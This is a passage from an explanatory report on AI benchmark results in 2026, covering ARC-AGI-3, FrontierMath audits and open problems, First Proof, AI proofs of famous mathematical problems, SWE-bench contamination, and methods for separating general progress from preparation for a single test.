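With adapters, GPT-6.2 leads, but the three models score within 3 points of one another, so the test hardly separates them. Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, and the scores are 31 points apart. If a forecaster had chosen "90 percent on ARC-AGI-3" as a signpost in March, it would have been passed in September or not at all, depending on the harness. The forecaster could not have known in March to specify a harness, because the official leaderboard was supposed to have none.

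ARC Prize defines beating the test as matching human efficiency, on average, across all the private games. GPT-6.2 has done this on the semi-private half. The fully private half is for the contest, in which entrants must publish their solutions and run them offline, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models cannot take part.

Tufa Labs, the group behind StochasticGoose, won the contest with 72.56 percent. Its approach had changed considerably between the preview and its mid-year entry, The Duck. That entry used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, which wrote and ran Python code to examine the game, much as the Duke harness had allowed. The team reported that hand-made tools made the model perform worse, and that the gains came from better base models and from letting the model see the grid as an image. The third-placed entry at mid-year also got its best score with its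 extra components switched off.

These reports fit the view that much of the teams' success came from general progress in open models, although the teams chose their methods for this test and the models' makers may have trained them on games. As with Chen's score on ARC-AGI-2, leaked items are unlikely to explain the 72.56 percent, because the games were fully private.

Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which required a score of 100 percent. ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027, about a year after ARC-AGI-3. Its policy is to replace its tests roughly once a year as the hidden items become more exposed. The organisers want the new test to measure what they call the invention gap, with tasks that require a new idea and not just known ones.

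## Mathematics tests and unsolved problems as targets, 2026

ARC Prize hopes to test for new ideas in 2027. Makers of mathematics tests were already trying to do this in 2026 by giving AI systems problems that nobody had solved. One reason was that AI systems soon became able to solve hard exam questions. In less than two years, the best models had gone from solving almost none of FrontierMath to solving nearly all of its hardest tier.

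### FrontierMath after its audit

A June 2026 audit found errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed 5, leaving 295. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43. Twelve of the 338 remaining problems are public, and scores normally cover only the private ones.

Before the audit, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 38 percent of the private problems in Tier 4. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88 percent in June, according to the technology blog Digital Applied (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent for that model, or all but one of the 41 private problems. The record is now 100 percent, so Tier 4 is saturated.

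If the stored answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit. Suppose a share e of the problems is faulty in this way. A model that can solve a share p of the sound problems will then score about

score = p(1 − e),

and even a perfect model can't score above 1 − e. In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems had faults. If every fault had made the right answer count as wrong, a model that could solve 88 percent of the sound problems would have scored only about 55 percent on the old version. A forecaster who compared GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent with Fable 5's 88 percent could therefore have mistaken up to 33 points of correction for progress. The true figure is probably lower, since an error in a problem need not change its answer.

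Faulty problems can also make a test look harder than it is. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70 percent of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that models had by then solved 57 percent of the problems at least once. The audit later found faults in about 43 percent of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so some problems that seemed out of reach may have had wrong recorded answers. A forecaster who had chosen 80 percent as a signpost might have waited for a score no model could reach.

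Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. Rankings had also held up better than scores with ImageNet. Epoch AI considers the original error rate comparable to that of other major benchmarks, so undetected errors probably limit the highest possible score on many of them too.

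### Problems with no answer to leak

An unsolved problem has no answer key that could leak or contain a mistake. A developer can still target the problem, but can pass only by solving it. A solution is hard to check because no expert has seen it before.

Epoch AI piloted FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 and expanded it to 50 problems on 31 July. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians proposed the problems and a board of three, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviewed them. Even a problem in the lowest of the four tiers of importance must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it.

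Every problem comes with a verifier, a program that tests a proposed solution. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians had looked for one for decades. A computer can easily check a candidate by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

Epoch AI gives each model four attempts at a problem, with up to a million tokens of output per attempt. It retires a problem once someone solves it, so it does not report percentage scores. It estimates, very roughly, that 10 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution a verifier could accept. Litt points out that nobody will therefore know when the test is saturated.

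GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first solution in March 2026, to a problem about hypergraphs. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that models from Google and Anthropic could also solve it some of the time. Epoch AI dropped the problem in July because it decided the problem had never been important enough to include. It had dropped another in March, after an AI system produced a solution. Forecasters fix signposts in advance partly to prevent such changes, but a problem that three companies' models could solve soon after its publication was probably easier than it had looked.

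In August an Anthropic researcher reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668 and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. The same month, a team working with AI solved a problem about a symmetry structure called the Mathieu group M23. Epoch AI credited that solution to humans because one member of the team said that nobody could clearly separate the human and AI contributions. In September Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for solutions in which AI was essential but did not work alone. A forecaster using "AI solves one of these problems" as a signpost would have needed a rule for classifying joint work from the start.

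Epoch AI owns these problems and offers access to the verifiers for sale to anyone, though only OpenAI has bought it so far. A company with a verifier can generate thousands of candidate solutions and check them automatically, or use the verifier's results to train a model. Both are forms of targeting, but a false solution can pass only if the verifier has a loophole.

The verifiers also limit what the test can cover. A computer could confirm a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, by checking a single number, but it could not confirm an ordinary written proof of the hypothesis this way. The test therefore could not include the year's best-known mathematical result, which was an ordinary written proof.

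### Counting the failures

Software can also check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that gives a model $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each of 68 problems in Lean. Bloom chose problems he considered both important and difficult from 652 unsolved questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

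Astra solved three more problems after Epoch AI gave it many more attempts with larger budgets. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but the whole effort cost more than $220,000 because nearly all the attempts failed. Announcing only the five solutions and their individual costs would have been accurate but very misleading.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom argue that companies' demonstrations fall short of a systematic study for this sort of reason. Their own test is biased in the other direction, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page argument, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Astra may have failed on some problems because it could not translate an idea into Lean within $300.

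### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, uses questions that its contributors have solved but not published. The answers aren't online, and experts can judge whether a different proof is also right. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (2026) and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. Companies and the public had a week to try the questions.

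According to Harvard University, AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems. The organisers could not be sure of much more because they had not planned to grade the entries, some proofs were almost impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much a mathematician had helped.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a much stricter procedure:

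1. Contributors supplied a problem with a proof of at most eight pages, and stated in advance how new and how difficult they thought it was. They agreed not to work for AI companies during the project.
2. In April they tried the problems on several commercial models, under terms that stopped the companies from keeping the data. The organisers discarded two problems that followed quickly from published work. The models solved none of the ten that they kept.
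3. First Proof ran four AI systems on its own cloud account. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.
4. Thirty mathematicians graded the solutions, which carried animal names in place of the systems' own. A solution passed if it needed at most minor corrections.

The October round followed a similar procedure. Its results come from First Proof (2026), which also compares them with the June ones.

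| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Time allowed | One week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who ran the systems | Entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Problems solved by at least one system | At least 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Best single system | Not graded | 7 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model without a harness | Not graded | 5 | 7 |

ProofCouncil, an academic harness that makes many calls to a commercial model, was the best system in both graded rounds. In October, it solved two more of the ten problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, but it cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for Astra.

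The June referees found that the systems did best on problems close to published work. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a Möbius band problem he had solved a few years earlier. Three systems solved the variant by adapting his published proof, and several solutions reused his wording or labels without citing him. On a problem about random heat flow, one system found an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made real progress on a problem from metric geometry.

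Developers can't easily target First Proof in a way that would mislead a forecaster, because they know the format but not the questions, which are new every round. To prepare for it, they have to train a model to prove research-level statements, which is what mathematicians want such a model to do. DARPA's desert races were similar in that the course was a sample of the task itself.

The test is small, so a rise from five to seven correct answers, on different questions, could easily be chance. The cost is a clearer sign of progress, since it cost $117 to run OpenAI's model on the ten problems in June.

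The October round also included a system built on Kimi K3, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every solution it submitted had major errors, and the referees thought it generally weaker than the leading model of ten months earlier. Epoch AI had estimated that models with public weights trailed the leading closed models by about four months across general benchmarks. One explanation for the difference is that preparation for benchmarks raises some developers' scores more than others'. But this was a single system, and its harness may have been poor.

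### Famous problems as targets

Famous unsolved problems are also announced challenges, and they are unusually attractive because everyone in the field already agrees that they are hard. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten came with Lean proofs. OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

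OpenAI spent far more on its next target, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, the equivalent of one agent working for a century. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that credit for the discovery is in dispute.

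*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to an internal model and released results on 372 of them on 6 October. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of the results came from one agent and one prompt.

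If the failures took as long as the successes, all 4,000 attempts used about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Navier–Stokes effort used 880,000 agent-hours, more than 70 times as much, on one prize problem. An hour of ChatGPT Pro may use more computation than an agent-hour, but even if it used ten times as much, the Navier–Stokes effort would have taken about seven times the computation of all 4,000 attempts.

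This spending does not make the proof less valid but, as with o3's high score on ARC-AGI-1, it limits what a forecaster can infer. The result is weak evidence of how often a model would solve a problem this difficult if nobody focused on it.

Companies also pursued the same targets. The Riemann hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, all have real part 1/2. The most striking paper in OpenAI's October release, 199 pages long and checked in Lean, proves that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. That result did not come from the standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the full hypothesis.

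### Beyond the chosen problems

If AI had advanced only on problems that companies selected, its successes would be a poor guide to its general ability in mathematics. djbinder (2026) checked this in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, using a list that no company had drawn up. The list ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and includes those that remain unsolved as well as those since solved. AI, or people with heavy AI assistance, resolved 32 of the top 100 in about six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined. No earlier year had seen more than four resolved.

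Ranking problems by how often papers mention them prevents a company from reporting only its successes, but fame still influences the results. The problems mentioned most are also the ones that bring a company the most publicity, and counting mentions favours problems with a recognisable name. The count also doesn't show how much anybody spent, so the results could reflect very large efforts on a few dozen famous problems and little progress on anything else.

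A ranking by importance shows a similar pattern, with some of the same bias. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models judge which of two matters more. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release alone included results on 90 of the 500.

Random sampling is a better test of whether fame mattered. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly chose 200 mathematics papers that contained conjectures and had been posted since February 2026, and took one conjecture from each. They gave the conjectures to OpenAI's models in up to three rounds, using a stronger model each time. Running a conjecture through all three rounds cost about $3. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and a fresh copy of the same model accepted 84 percent of them.

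That is a high rate for problems that no company had chosen, but many of the solutions were slight. About 60 percent of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds were stock examples that a specialist would try early. Some exploited careless wording. One model refuted a conjecture with a single-point graph, which the conjecture's author had presumably not meant to include. Many new conjectures have also never had a serious attempt, and later papers had already settled some of these. Jenne and colleagues did not ask experts to check the results and warn against reading the totals as a rate of newly solved problems.

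The four sets of problems produced very different rates:

| Problems | Who chose them | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 recent conjectures | Random draw | About $3 at most for a typical conjecture | 125 proposed solutions (63%) |
| About 4,000 open problems | OpenAI | Mostly one agent and one prompt | 372 results (9%) |
| 68 Erdős problems | Thomas Bloom | $300 each | 2 solved (3%) |
| 100 most-mentioned problems | Count of mentions | Anyone's, without limit | 32 resolved |

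Among the first three sets, the success rate falls as the problems get harder, as expected if ability in mathematics had risen generally. The famous problems are at least as hard as Bloom's, yet a far larger share of them were solved. Part of the reason is that Epoch AI ran its test in the summer, while the count of solved famous problems runs to December and includes work with stronger internal models. The rest of the difference is probably due to greater effort on the famous problems. On this evidence, the gains extended well beyond the chosen targets, but companies' spending strongly affected which of the hardest problems were solved.

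The gains also extended beyond counterexamples. When Epoch AI relaunched its open problems in the summer, Romik predicted in its *About FrontierMath* that for at least a year AI breakthroughs would be fairly short and lean heavily towards counterexamples. Within months OpenAI had published its 199-page paper, and only 21 percent of the October results were counterexamples. djbinder found that among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

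Mathematicians' use of AI supports the same conclusion, and companies did not choose the problems these mathematicians worked on. Epoch AI found that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April. Six percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may reflect greater willingness to admit using AI, but that would not explain why some authors credited it with contributing to the research.

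Doing well across many areas of mathematics does not show that a model can do well in other fields. A computer can often check a mathematical result, as it can the answer to a grid puzzle, so developers can train a model on its successful attempts. They can't easily do this for managing a project or advising a client, where it may take months to tell whether the result is good, and people may disagree.

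The model that led in mathematics did not lead in software engineering, even though computers can check much of the work in that field. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on its index of mathematical ability but 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The difference is modest, but a forecaster who ranked the two models by their mathematics scores would have put them in the wrong order for programming. Those scores would have been an even weaker guide to other kinds of paid work.

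## Separating general progress from preparation for one test

When a model scores high on a famous test, a forecaster needs to know how much of that performance would carry over to work the developer had not prepared it for. To estimate this, researchers can write new questions of the same kind, give every model the same practice before testing it, compare the score with the model's scores on other tests, or test one skill repeatedly in slightly different forms. Each method accounts for some kinds of preparation but not others, and some require more access to commercial models than companies usually give.

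### New questions of the same kind

A model that has memorised a test's questions should do worse on new ones. The comparison is fair only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones, which had proved difficult to arrange in the ImageNet retest. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new word problems. To keep the difficulty similar, they matched GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

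Several checks suggested that the new problems were a good match for the old ones. When the researchers hid one new problem among four old ones, people picked it out 22 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K was published also did about equally well on both sets.

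Some newer models scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, the worst by about 8 percent, and the Phi and Mistral families did so at almost every size. Models that could more easily reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, as one would expect if they had memorised some of it. But the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 percent but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

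This is good evidence that the leading models of 2024 had not relied on memorised answers. As with the Kaggle contests, however, it doesn't show whether the models had practised that type of problem. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced a 19-point lead on GSM8K to such practice. The two studies tested different sets of models, but practice, which new questions cannot detect, had a larger effect than memorisation.

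New questions can also repeat the old ones' weaknesses. The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, reports that at least half of MMMU Pro can be answered without seeing the pictures, although the test is meant to require looking at them. A fresh set written in the same way would probably have the same shortcut, so scores would stay about as high.

### A contest with questions from the future

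Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, designed an AI contest to rule out memorisation of the test questions. In *Konwinski Prize*, at the end of 2024, he offered $1 million for the first open-source AI to solve more than 90 percent of a new version of SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real faults in public software. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (2025) reports that 616 teams had entered by the March deadline. The organisers started collecting the test questions only after that deadline, so no entrant could have trained on them.

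The contest winner solved 7.5 percent of the questions. In August 2025, the best commercial models were scoring about 75 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the original questions. The gap combines any effect of memorisation with differences in the models, the set-up and the difficulty of the questions. To separate these, the organisers would have had to run the contest entries on the old questions as well. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* describes the 7.5 percent as the result of "top AI models", which makes the gap look like proof of mass memorisation, although it also notes that the contest was aimed at smaller models.

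### Why OpenAI dropped two programming tests

OpenAI found more direct signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create. On 23 February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty questions and contamination.

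The company audited 138 of the 500 questions, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each question, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138. Some automatic checks required a specific function name that was not given in the question, and others tested for features that nobody had asked for.

That is about 82 faulty questions, or 16 percent of the test. A model that could solve every sound question, but had no way to know the unstated requirements, would score about 84 percent. The record at the time was 80.9 percent, so nearly all further progress would have had to come from lucky guesses or from knowledge of the published fixes. If Konwinski's new questions had a similar share of faults, even a model that solved every sound question would have missed the 90 percent target.

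Faulty questions can also help detect memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 questions that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the checks required a setting called "edit_only" that the question did not mention, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. Those 31 questions were worth about 6 percentage points, roughly as much as the record had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. Recalled fixes could in principle explain a rise of this size, though OpenAI did not show that they did.

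OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash recited the fix. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given some away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The results show that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores.

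OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the test's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only 70 percent of those tasks were sound, at least 10 points of that score came from broken ones. But an independent audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that between 15 and 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable. If the figure is 15 percent, a model could have reached 80.3 percent by solving only sound tasks.

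Changing the test set-up can also raise scores without any improvement in the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch AI improved its harness and raised its token limits. Comparing results on old and new questions therefore requires running both with the same set-up.

### Giving every model the same practice

Preparation for a type of question is easier to detect when the models being compared are all given more of it. If one model leads another only because it was trained on such questions, its lead should shrink once both have had plenty of that training, whereas a more capable model should stay ahead.

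Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 100,000 practice questions from other multiple-choice tests to prepare models for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematical problems to prepare them for GSM8K. They trained every model on the relevant set three times over, then fitted the scores to the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in the original training, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ measures the newer models' advantage at equal computation. Practice brought θ close to zero on both tests because older models gained far more from it than newer ones, which had apparently already had similar practice.

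The method also removed nearly all of an advantage that the researchers had created themselves. They had given some older models extra practice, and these models led the same models without it by 22 points on GSM8K. The lead fell to 0.6 points after both groups trained on the practice problems.

In a later study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) examined how equal practice affects rankings. They trained a separate copy of each of 61 models for each of 24 tests and compared the rankings before and after training. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

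| | Without practice | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between two tests | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average τ between the two mathematics tests | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variation explained by a single factor | 70% | 86% |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two tests rank about 76 percent of model pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means about 88 percent. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. A forecaster comparing such models could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion from an ordinary leaderboard, even one for the right subject.

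The practice seems to have revealed existing differences between the models rather than simply making them more alike. Before any practice, the researchers ranked the models by how well they predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For models without instruction training, this ranking agreed closely with the test rankings after practice, with an average τ of 0.78.

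### What equal practice cannot settle

A leading model's skill can be real even if other models catch up after the same practice. Someone who has practised chess is better at it, even if a beginner could reach the same level by practising as much. Testing models after equal practice estimates what they could learn to do, while an ordinary test measures what they can do now. A company choosing a model to use tomorrow needs the ordinary score, but a forecaster asking whether developers have found a better way to build AI learns more from the scores after practice.

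If a small amount of practice closes a gap, it probably taught the model how to handle the format rather than a difficult new ability. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, needed only one question with a known answer, on which they first trained the model with reinforcement learning. They then had the model answer the test questions many times, without the answer key, and rewarded whichever answer it gave most often.

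They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and to versions of it that other groups had trained further in reasoning. In the developers' own papers, those versions scored 27 points higher than the original on average, though some of this gap may have been due to differences in set-up. After the practice, the gap almost disappeared. But versions trained on answers from DeepSeek's stronger R1 model kept their lead, which suggests that they had learned something the practice could not provide.

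When Wang and Heckel trained on half of the test's questions and tested on the other half, the two scores were almost the same, even though training on a test's own questions looks like cheating. Their method also avoids a weakness of the earlier studies, whose results can depend on the practice material. In their comparison, accuracy on one mathematics test varied by more than 16 percentage points with the choice of practice set, so an evaluator could favour a model by picking the set that suited it.

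### Reading a surplus

If a model does much better on one test than its other scores predict, its developer may have prepared it for that test. This method relies on models ranking in largely the same order across tests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the tests in its collection, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics or programming, and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

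Those figures somewhat overstate how well the tests agree. Some pairs of tests had only a few models in common, and some covered models released years apart. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, so the agreement may be weaker among the leading current models, which forecasters care about most.

Epoch AI's capabilities index uses this agreement to estimate a general capability factor, the single statistical dimension that explains most differences between models across many tests. The index's formula, σ(a(C − D)), can then predict a model's score on a particular test from the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D and steepness a. In an invented example, D is 150 and a is 0.15. An analyst estimates each model's C from its other tests, so that a high score on this one can't raise the prediction.

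| Model (invented) | Capability from other tests | Predicted score | Actual score | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 140 | 18% | 20% | +2 |
| X | 150 | 50% | 46% | −4 |
| Y | 155 | 68% | 88% | +20 |
| Z | 160 | 82% | 79% | −3 |

Model Y beats Model Z on this test, although its other results are weaker. The formula predicts Model Y's score of 88 percent for a model with a capability of about 163. If such predictions usually miss by 3 or 4 points, a score 20 points above the prediction for Model Y is too large a gap to attribute to chance, and targeting is one possible explanation.

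A better harness could also explain the gap. In ARC Prize's experiment, one raised a model's score on a single game from 0 to 97 percent. Model Y may also be a specialist. The analyst should therefore look at tests of the same skill that Y's developer has not advertised. If Y also scores about 20 points higher than predicted on those tests, it is probably good at the skill. If it does so only on the famous test, it is much more likely that the developer targeted that test.

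The method fails if every developer targets the test equally. Suppose the test has a difficulty of 150, and preparation helps each model as much as 10 extra points of capability (C) would. Because (C + 10) − 150 equals C − 140, the scores will perfectly fit a test with a difficulty of 140. No model will show a surplus, and the analyst will underestimate the test's difficulty. Estimating the difficulty from models released before the test became public would avoid this, but on a hard test those models may all score near zero, which is little help in estimating its difficulty.

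### Whether the general factor is an ability

AI models have specialities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a statistical analysis in which one general factor accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Models that ranked high on a second, much weaker factor did well at tasks such as operating a computer, but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". A Claude model could therefore score higher than expected on an office-work test and lower than expected on FrontierMath even if Anthropic had targeted neither. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it fits the results of September 2026, when a Claude model led Epoch AI's software engineering index and GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics.

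A more serious problem, according to the same article, is that the general factor itself may come from preparation. Scores on different tests would correlate if one underlying ability improved a model at everything, but also if the abilities were unrelated and developers worked on all of them before each release, for example by buying training data for every subject. A well-funded developer's models would then do better on every test, and the statistics would look much the same. In that case, a score that matched the prediction could owe as much to preparation as one far above it.

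Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence that abilities are unrelated, since Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. The equal-practice results, however, suggest that abilities are related. Giving all the models the same practice raised the general factor's share of the variation from 70 to 86 percent, though it should have weakened the factor if uneven preparation had created it. The factor also tracked the amount of computation used to train each model. But Zhang and colleagues compared models ranging from tiny to moderately large, and size alone may dominate such a comparison. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold among the leading commercial models.

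A more direct approach is to test something developers are unlikely to have prepared for. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reported that models had improved at puzzles from a game whose name Epoch AI keeps secret, and that on MirrorCode they did nearly as well in little-used programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that training carries over to tasks outside the training data. But both tasks are fairly close to things developers do train for, such as logic puzzles and programming, and the results are weaker evidence about work that a computer can't easily check.

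The same article describes a test on which progress had not carried over. Models played a long strategy board game repeatedly and improved little, if at all, with experience. A forecaster who wonders whether high scores on ARC-AGI-3 reflect a general ability to learn from experience could check whether newer models improve more over repeated games.

### Repeated tries and close variants

A model can also pass because it has learned a narrow version of a skill. Small changes to the question may reveal this, as when GPT-5.2 lost 14 points on ARC puzzles after researchers replaced the digits with other symbols. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined such changes with repeated tries. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

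Humanity's First Exam has 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models. The five best answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent.

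The difference was much greater for weaker models. Each of the 12 models that the researchers compared in detail scored at least 98.5 percent when one success in four tries was enough. When the models had to be right consistently, their scores ranged from 19 to 92 percent. A company that reported only the best of several tries could make a very unreliable model look almost equal to the leader.

Stricter scoring could explain nearly all of the fall from about 97 to 86 percent, even if the variants were no harder than the originals. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time, and sixteen in a row 61 percent of the time. The fall therefore does not show that the leading models had learned narrow tricks. Testing for narrow preparation would require scoring each answer separately and comparing accuracy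 on the originals and the variants.

A failure does not always reflect weak reasoning. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra time to think helped much less with visual perception than with text.

The choice of questions also makes later models look more improved than they are. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and some of those errors will have been bad luck. In an extreme example from shash42, a model gets 70 percent of a set of questions right, and the designer keeps only the ones it missed. If errors are pure chance, a new model of the same ability will score 70 percent on a test where the old one scored zero. Real errors also depend on how hard each question is, but part of the rise in score would still come from selecting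 questions this way.

The test may become more useful over time for detecting whether developers have targeted it. The researchers wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them. If future models do much better on the published questions than on the hidden ones, memorisation will be a likely reason.

### What outsiders can check

| Method | What it requires | Possible without the developer's help? |
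|---|---|---|
| New questions | Question writers and access to the model | Yes |
| Surplus over other tests | Published scores on many tests | Yes |
| Repeated tries and variants | Question writers and money for many runs | Yes |
| Equal practice | A way to train the model further | Only if its weights are public or the company sells such training |
| Search of the training data | The data itself | Rarely |

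Outsiders can look for memorised questions, narrow skills and unusually strong results on one test. They find it much harder to measure practice on look-alike tasks, which was the main worry with ARC-AGI-2. Giving every model the same practice before testing is the best tool for this, but Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers do not easily allow customers to train their models. Many newer tests also come without practice questions. Wang and Heckel's method removes most of the need for them, but testers must still train the model.

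Even the methods open to outsiders have drawbacks. To test commercial models on GSM1k, the researchers had to send the problems through company interfaces. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the problems, but withheld a few in case that happened. Outsiders can also prompt a model for test material it may have memorised, as OpenAI did with its rivals' models. A correct answer, like Deep Think's use of ARC's colour code, shows that the model was exposed to such material but not how much the exposure helped.

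A developer could measure how much look-alike tasks help by training two copies of a model, one with those tasks and one without, and testing both. Repeating all of a large model's training would be very expensive, but the developer could repeat only the final stage or use a smaller model. ARC Prize had no such comparison for o3. A developer could also let an independent evaluator give its model the standard practice tasks on the developer's computers, so that the weights never left the company.

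Companies have little reason to volunteer for this while their rivals advertise ordinary scores. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, models the contest between developers as a game and proves that under present rules it has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing its strategy alone. If the organiser trains every model before testing it, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, in which the leaderboard ranks the models by their underlying quality. A leaderboard could make such training a condition of entry, but it might lose the leading commercial models, as ARC Prize's contests did by requiring entries to run offline and entrants to publish their methods.

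## What forecasters expected of these challenges and what followed

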